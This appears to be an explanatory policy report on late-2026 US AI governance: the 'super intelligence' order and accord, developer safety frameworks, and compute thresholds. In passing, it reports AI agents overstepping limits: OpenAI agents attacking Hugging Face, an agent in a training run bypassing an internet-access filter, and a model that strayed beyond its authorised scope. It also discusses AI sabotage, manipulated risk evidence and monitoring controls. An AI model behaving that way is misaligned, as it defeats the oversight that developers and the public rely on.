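On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities in most fields, so the term is much narrower than "AI".

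Trump's executive order of 29 September doesn't make that distinction. Its text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers a spam filter as well as a covered frontier model. Its only requirement is that federal agencies use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. They don't have to change earlier presidential actions, so "covered frontier model" remains in Executive Order 14409.

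A narrower definition may follow. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November. The same day, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the term mandatory. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Trump did not say in the post who would have to use the term or on what legal basis.

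Also on 29 September, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Although the title also mentions super intelligence, the commitments are for companies "training and deploying frontier models", a phrase the accord does not define. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

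The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409, and its item on unintended hacking addresses the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. It is also firmer than the Seoul commitments, which left outside assessment optional. But none of its four layers includes Seoul's promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each can choose an assessor that suits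 it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. At an event the same day, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories said, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

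The new term has caused some confusion abroad. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, by the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Since the American term officially means AI in general, the two names have the same scope, and a developer can't tell from either one which models the governments are worried about.

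On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Bessent's department already helps run the reviews of covered frontier models and leads the software clearinghouse. The force could coordinate that work, but creating it does not by itself oblige developers to do anything.

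A bill in Congress does define "superintelligence" and attach duties to it, but it uses the term in the older sense and would ban the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

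The bill would also pause work on any "advanced AI system", generally one trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and written safety rules in place. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and low enough to include GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bills expire when this Congress ends in January, but Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the next one.

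## How AI developers use the term in their own safety frameworks

No American law in force sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a frontier model, and developers set that limit themselves in their safety frameworks. Most of the large companies' frameworks have "frontier" in the title, but the companies' duties depend on whether a model can do specific dangerous things, and each company decides when its model can. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026 and disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

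### Seven frameworks compared

The table covers seven large developers. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, it gives the 2025 versions.

| Developer | Framework | Version | "Frontier" in the title | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | No | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | No | High and Critical capability levels |
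| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2025 | Yes | Ability to bring about a listed catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | Yes | Capability levels |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 2025 | Yes | Critical capability thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | No | Scores on chosen benchmarks |

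The companies with the three oldest frameworks use "frontier" in different ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "frontier developer" and "frontier model" without defining them. It does define "highly capable", which it applies to a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "frontier" to describe capabilities, not models. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* presents the company's framework as a way of keeping "our most advanced AI models" reliable and thoroughly tested.

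Google DeepMind defines frontier models relative to a company's other models, while the British definition is relative to all developers' models. Under Google DeepMind's definition, every developer's best models are frontier models, so trailing the leaders doesn't exempt a company from its own framework.

A developer can define "frontier AI" loosely in its safety framework because capability thresholds determine how each model is treated. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't reach the weapons threshold, whether or not it counts as frontier AI. Legislators need a more precise definition because companies have to know whether a law applies to them.

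Training compute determines which companies the state laws cover, and it used to help determine when Anthropic tested its models. Under the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements to a trained model. Now it publishes a report on its released models every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

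### From a threshold to a safeguard

Most frameworks follow the approach in the Seoul commitments. The developer lists dangers, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests its models against those thresholds. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to apply stronger safeguards before release or, for the worst dangers, during development.

A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it. Anthropic then applies what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft.

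Anthropic has three more thresholds:

- a model that lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise do it
- AI systems with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- AI systems that fully automate the work of large research teams or dramatically accelerate it, with AI research as the first field to watch

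Anthropic's list of thresholds does not include one for cyberattacks, the only danger measured under Trump's June 2026 order. The National Security Agency could therefore designate an Anthropic model as a covered frontier model even if it had reached none of Anthropic's own thresholds. OpenAI's framework does have a cyber category.

When a threshold is defined in words, someone still has to judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic at first relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms. It has since stopped listing the safeguards that future models will need. Anthropic now says a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. It concedes that developers may have very different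 ideas of a good argument, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. The FRONTIER Act would create assessors of roughly this kind, but only for the largest developers.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Since April 2026 it has also used a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. In February 2025 the company added that it would "aim to" inform the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not mitigated (Google DeepMind, 2025). California and New York have since required some reports to the state, but mostly for incidents that have already happened.

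### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

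Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

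The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

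Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could help a small team design a pandemic virus, but can't protect the weights from a hostile state. Two rivals have similar models with weaker security. The Seoul promise commits a company to stop if no safeguard can bring the risk below its threshold, whatever its rivals do. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can continue, but it must publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

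So the policy falls short of the Seoul text exactly when the temptation to continue is strongest. Anthropic could reply that signatories may revise their approach if they publish their reasons, which it did. But that provision is more naturally read as letting a company change how it keeps its promise than as letting it drop the promise. A better defence is that under the Seoul text, each company decides which risks are intolerable, so it could choose to tolerate risks that its rivals already create. Like the competitor clauses in the older frameworks, this could let standards fall to those of the least careful company.

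Holden Karnofsky, who had popularised if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, because the warning offered little protection to readers who took the main promise seriously.

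*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sided with the company. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that the company won't follow in practice. Whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic uses its new freedom and how other companies react.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

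Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would work at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company recorded the goal as finished on 6 October 2026. It built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties that tested its biological weapons filters from April to September. The goal was specific, with a deadline and a way to check it, which many safety promises lack, but Anthropic did the checking itself.

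In a Risk Report, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the benefits worth the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues against the risk of sabotage by the company's models in eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. Anthropic warns in the policy that once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, the people preparing it must consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

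### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research nine months after dropping the pledge. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains a large part of the doubling, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

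Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 x 9), not an 18-fold one. Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

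Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again in July, as it got closer to the threshold. The July version makes clear that AI tools don't cross the threshold if they only keep progress from slowing down. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, under the older rules, Anthropic (2026) had warned that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold.

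In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

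METR also estimated the trend from test scores. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). A company can't tell from an interval that wide whether it is just above or just below two. Employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the figure was right, most of the gain had not turned into faster progress.

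On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. In the passage Zinner quotes, it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, said that the model had not met the threshold. The two documents are consistent because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. Counting expected acceleration makes sense because scores show acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had failed to notice a past acceleration until afterwards.

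Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical work on AI development and search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on how its models tend to behave. The duty to delay probably doesn't apply, because it takes effect only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

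Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days after training, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

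Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* adds that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it is satisfied, whereas under the old policy outsiders could ask whether it had the safeguards that its threshold required.

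### What the Critical level required of OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. Under this framework, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development, even if it never intends to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to use. For cyber capability, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

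OpenAI published these levels in April 2025. Soon afterwards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the High threshold for cyber as vague and described the Critical one as "extremely high". It also said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI wanted from its safeguards against misuse. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and a few days of internal tests.

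Astra was then still in development, so the stricter rule affected it immediately. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was tightening its safeguards because of Astra's preliminary results and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across "all stages of the training process".

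OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

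A Critical rating therefore delayed Astra but did not stop its release. This is consistent with the Seoul promise, which allows a company to release a dangerous model if safeguards keep the risk within the company's threshold. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it tightened its controls sufficiently in four weeks or accepted weaker ones because it wanted to release the model in September.

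Later events gave some reason for doubt. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

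OpenAI's safeguards against its own agents had failed during training, before any customer was involved. Below the Critical level, most duties in the 2025 framework took effect only at release. The changes since August focus more on training and internal testing, where the summer's incidents happened. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company also planned to revise the rules themselves.

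### Separate documents for the law

Some companies now have documents for complying with the new laws in addition to their voluntary policies. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Of the two, only the document for regulators has "frontier" in its title.

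The two documents also cover different risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying the framework was for "frontier AI risks" that meet a specific definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. Under the previous version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, "harmful manipulation" is one of four risks with their own tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code requires its signatories to assess the same four risks, so OpenAI was again covering a subject close to the one it had dropped a year earlier.

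Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, according to a footnote in its policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That is a much higher threshold than in SB 53, where $1 billion in damage is enough. An AI attack on a port that caused $3 billion in damage could be a catastrophe under California law but not under Anthropic's policy.

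Keeping the documents separate lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it would risk promising a regulator. California can fine a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, but if OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is that document, the state probably can't fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a rule in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke a similar rule today, it could argue that the rule isn't in the document the law covers.

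### What outside reviewers have found

Stelling and colleagues have made the broadest comparison of the frameworks so far, and they ranked Anthropic first. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that still had the pause pledge, so that score can't be applied to the current version.

Reviewers of individual frameworks have mostly found that the rules have improved but outside control is weak. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a piece in a newsletter on frontier risk, judged the April 2026 version an improvement, mainly because of its Tracked Capability Levels and tougher security standard. But it called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

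In the autumn of 2026, METR researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. This let them check Anthropic's public claims, and they concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR relies on donations and doesn't take payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

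Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers state that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster too. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy.

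McCandlish's argument is a good one for hiding research methods but a weaker one for withholding forecasts of how future models will score, which METR could not publish either. A competitor would learn much less from a forecast of test scores than from a training method. Five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic declared its threshold met based on what it expected from future models, so outsiders would need the forecasts more than anything else to check the decision.

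## Which models and companies the definitions cover

In October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that scored higher than any listed rival on one cybersecurity test. It is almost certainly not a frontier model under California's law, New York's amended law or the FRONTIER Act, because Mistral seems to have used well under 10^26 operations to train it. Executive Order 14409 might cover it, but its threshold is secret. High training compute is still good evidence that a model is capable, but developers now get much more out of the same compute, so low compute has become poor evidence that a model is harmless.

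### Five hard cases

The table applies five definitions to the same cases. A question mark means that outsiders cannot check the answer.

| Case | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: closed, no published compute figure | Yes | Very probably (?) | Very probably (?) | Very probably (?) | Unknown (?) |
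| Mistral Large 4: open weights | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Unknown (?) |
| Small model distilled from a frontier model | Only if it matches the best models | Not if its own training stays below 10^26 (?) | Same as SB 53 (?) | Same as SB 53 (?) | Depends on its hacking ability (?) |
| Model used only inside its developer | Yes, if it matches the best models (?) | Yes, above 10^26 (?) | Yes, above 10^26 and with a link to New York (?) | Yes, above 10^26 (?) | Possibly, if the developer asks (?) |
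| Laboratory with a model above 10^26 and almost no revenue | Only if it signed | Yes, but not as a large developer | Yes, but not as a large developer | Yes, in the lowest tier | No revenue test; depends on the model (?) |

Most duties in the state laws apply to individual models. OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer, but if it trained a flagship model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, it would not have to publish a transparency report on that model. Outsiders who saw no report could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the law. They know even less about which models the executive order covers, since nobody has said whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

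Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which apply to Large 4 if it matches the most advanced models. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports that the preview version scored 38.4 on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Astra scored 52.7, which suggests that Large 4 falls short. But on a test of legal work, Large 4 scored 15.8% and Astra 5.4%. The Seoul definition doesn't specify which "capabilities" a model must match, so Mistral could defend either including or excluding Large 4.

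New York removed its clause on distilled models in March 2026, so the American definitions now mostly leave them out. According to a summary by IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York now counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes the developer makes to that model, as California does. On the most natural reading, if a developer trains a small model from scratch on a large model's answers, the large model's compute does not count towards the small one's total. It probably does count if the developer makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and retraining the rest, because that modifies an existing model. Two models with the same abilities could therefore have a different legal status because their developers made them in different ways.

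A similar problem comes up when a developer distils several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to reproduce what they could do. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies whether the compute used to train the specialists counts toward the final model's total. If it doesn't, a developer could do much of its most expensive training on models it never releases and leave that compute out of the total.

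A model that never leaves its developer can still count as a frontier model in California, because the definition depends on training. The public may never hear of it, though, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that "deploy" does not include giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are confidential. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in San Francisco.

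The White House text of the executive order lets a developer ask about models "under development". But officials get access in the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners. If the developer has no such plan, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days.

### The compute calculation

Researchers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute = 6 x active parameters x training tokens

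Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. About two are for making a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many smaller networks. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that it has 128 of them and uses only four for each step, plus one that is always on. At launch, press reports gave the number of active parameters as 49 billion. To reach California's threshold with 49 billion active parameters, a developer needs

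10^26 / (6 x 49 billion) = 3.4 x 10^14 tokens,

or 340 trillion. Mistral (2026) now gives the figure as 52 billion, which lowers the answer to about 320 trillion. Either number is far beyond what comparable developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 9.7 x 10^24 operations, a little under a tenth of the threshold. The figure leaves out the training that came afterwards, including the specialists.

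The press coverage of Large 4 gives no token count, but the hardware allows a rough upper limit on training compute. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral trained the model for two months on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, followed by three weeks of reinforcement learning. If every chip did 2 x 10^15 useful operations per second for all eleven or so weeks, a generous assumption for this hardware, the total would be about 5.6 x 10^25 operations, a little over half the threshold. The true figure is probably much lower.

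By the same arithmetic, the leading closed models appear to pass the threshold easily. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in six days. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, estimated that the company's largest competitors have between several hundred thousand and a million chips. His estimate may be high, since he had no reason to understate his rivals' advantage, but even a tenth of the lower figure would reach the threshold within a month.

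A developer can stay below 10^26 operations with a very large model without trying to avoid the law. If Large 4 used all of its 1.05 trillion parameters for every token, Mistral would reach the threshold after training it on 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used. Because the model uses only about 5% of its parameters for each token, Mistral would need about twenty times as many tokens to reach the threshold. Developers choose this design because it makes models cheaper to train and run.

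Other leading open-weight models are in the same position. The scores and parameter counts below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The last column shows the formula's result for each model.

| Model | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | 400 trillion |
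| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | 420 trillion |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | 160 trillion |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | 930 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | 1,040 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | 49 to 52 billion | 320 to 340 trillion |

If developers trained each of the six models on 33 trillion tokens, even Kimi K3 would need only 2 x 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The real totals could be several times higher, because developers use different amounts of data and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning.

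The European threshold of 10^25 falls in the middle of this group. If Large 4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold by about 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall about 3% short before its later training and might exceed the threshold afterwards. Mistral does not specify in its documents how it classifies Large 4 under EU law, as news.at notes.

### Does compute pick out the most dangerous models?

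The case for using training compute to find the most dangerous models depends on four assumptions:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. A model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends.
3. A given amount of compute buys about the same ability from one year to the next.
4. The models that are most capable overall are also the most dangerous.

Large differences in training compute correspond to differences in ability, and nobody trains a model like Astra with the compute that went into GPT-3. Among models of similar size, compute is a much weaker guide. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement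 learning, which at the time improved a model with less compute than a larger first stage of training did. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so this may have been a temporary exception.

Reinforcement learning has clearly continued to improve models since then. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of carrying out tasks through typed commands, rose from 28% to 41% in the three weeks between the preview and the release of its weights. The gain took at most about a third more time on the same hardware. The state laws include reinforcement learning in the total number of operations, but a million operations of it can improve a particular skill much more than a million operations of predicting text, and both add the same amount to the total.

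Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better when the user allows more of it, so their abilities are not settled when training ends. By the formula, the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the V4 family, took 2.5 x 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. DeepSeek found that the smaller model got comparable results on reasoning tasks when it could reason for longer, though it still knew fewer facts and did worse on the hardest autonomous tasks. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for some missing training compute, but not all of it. None of the compute thresholds include operations that take place when people use a model, and a developer could not count those in advance.

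Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) compares DeepSeek's new V4.1-Flash with its larger V4-Pro. After initial training, the two performed about equally well on the company's tests, although the new model activates 8 or 16 billion parameters and the old one activates 49 billion. If DeepSeek used a similar amount of data for both, training the new model took a third of the compute or less. The company attributes part of the improvement to better data selection. A single comparison by a developer of its own products can't establish a rate of progress, but even a much slower rate would soon matter. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a result that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take about 3 x 10^25 a year later and about 10^25 a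 year after that.

The last assumption, that general ability and danger go together, is the hardest to judge. Large 4 scored 82% on a cyber test called CyberGym-E2E, the highest result in the Tom's Hardware comparison, even though it was well behind the leaders in general ability. This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, because Astra, which scored 0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 1%, both declined some of the tasks. Astra was well ahead of Large 4 on the other two cyber tests, with 37% against 16% on one of them. Large 4 is probably not better at hacking than Astra, but it may refuse fewer hacking tasks.

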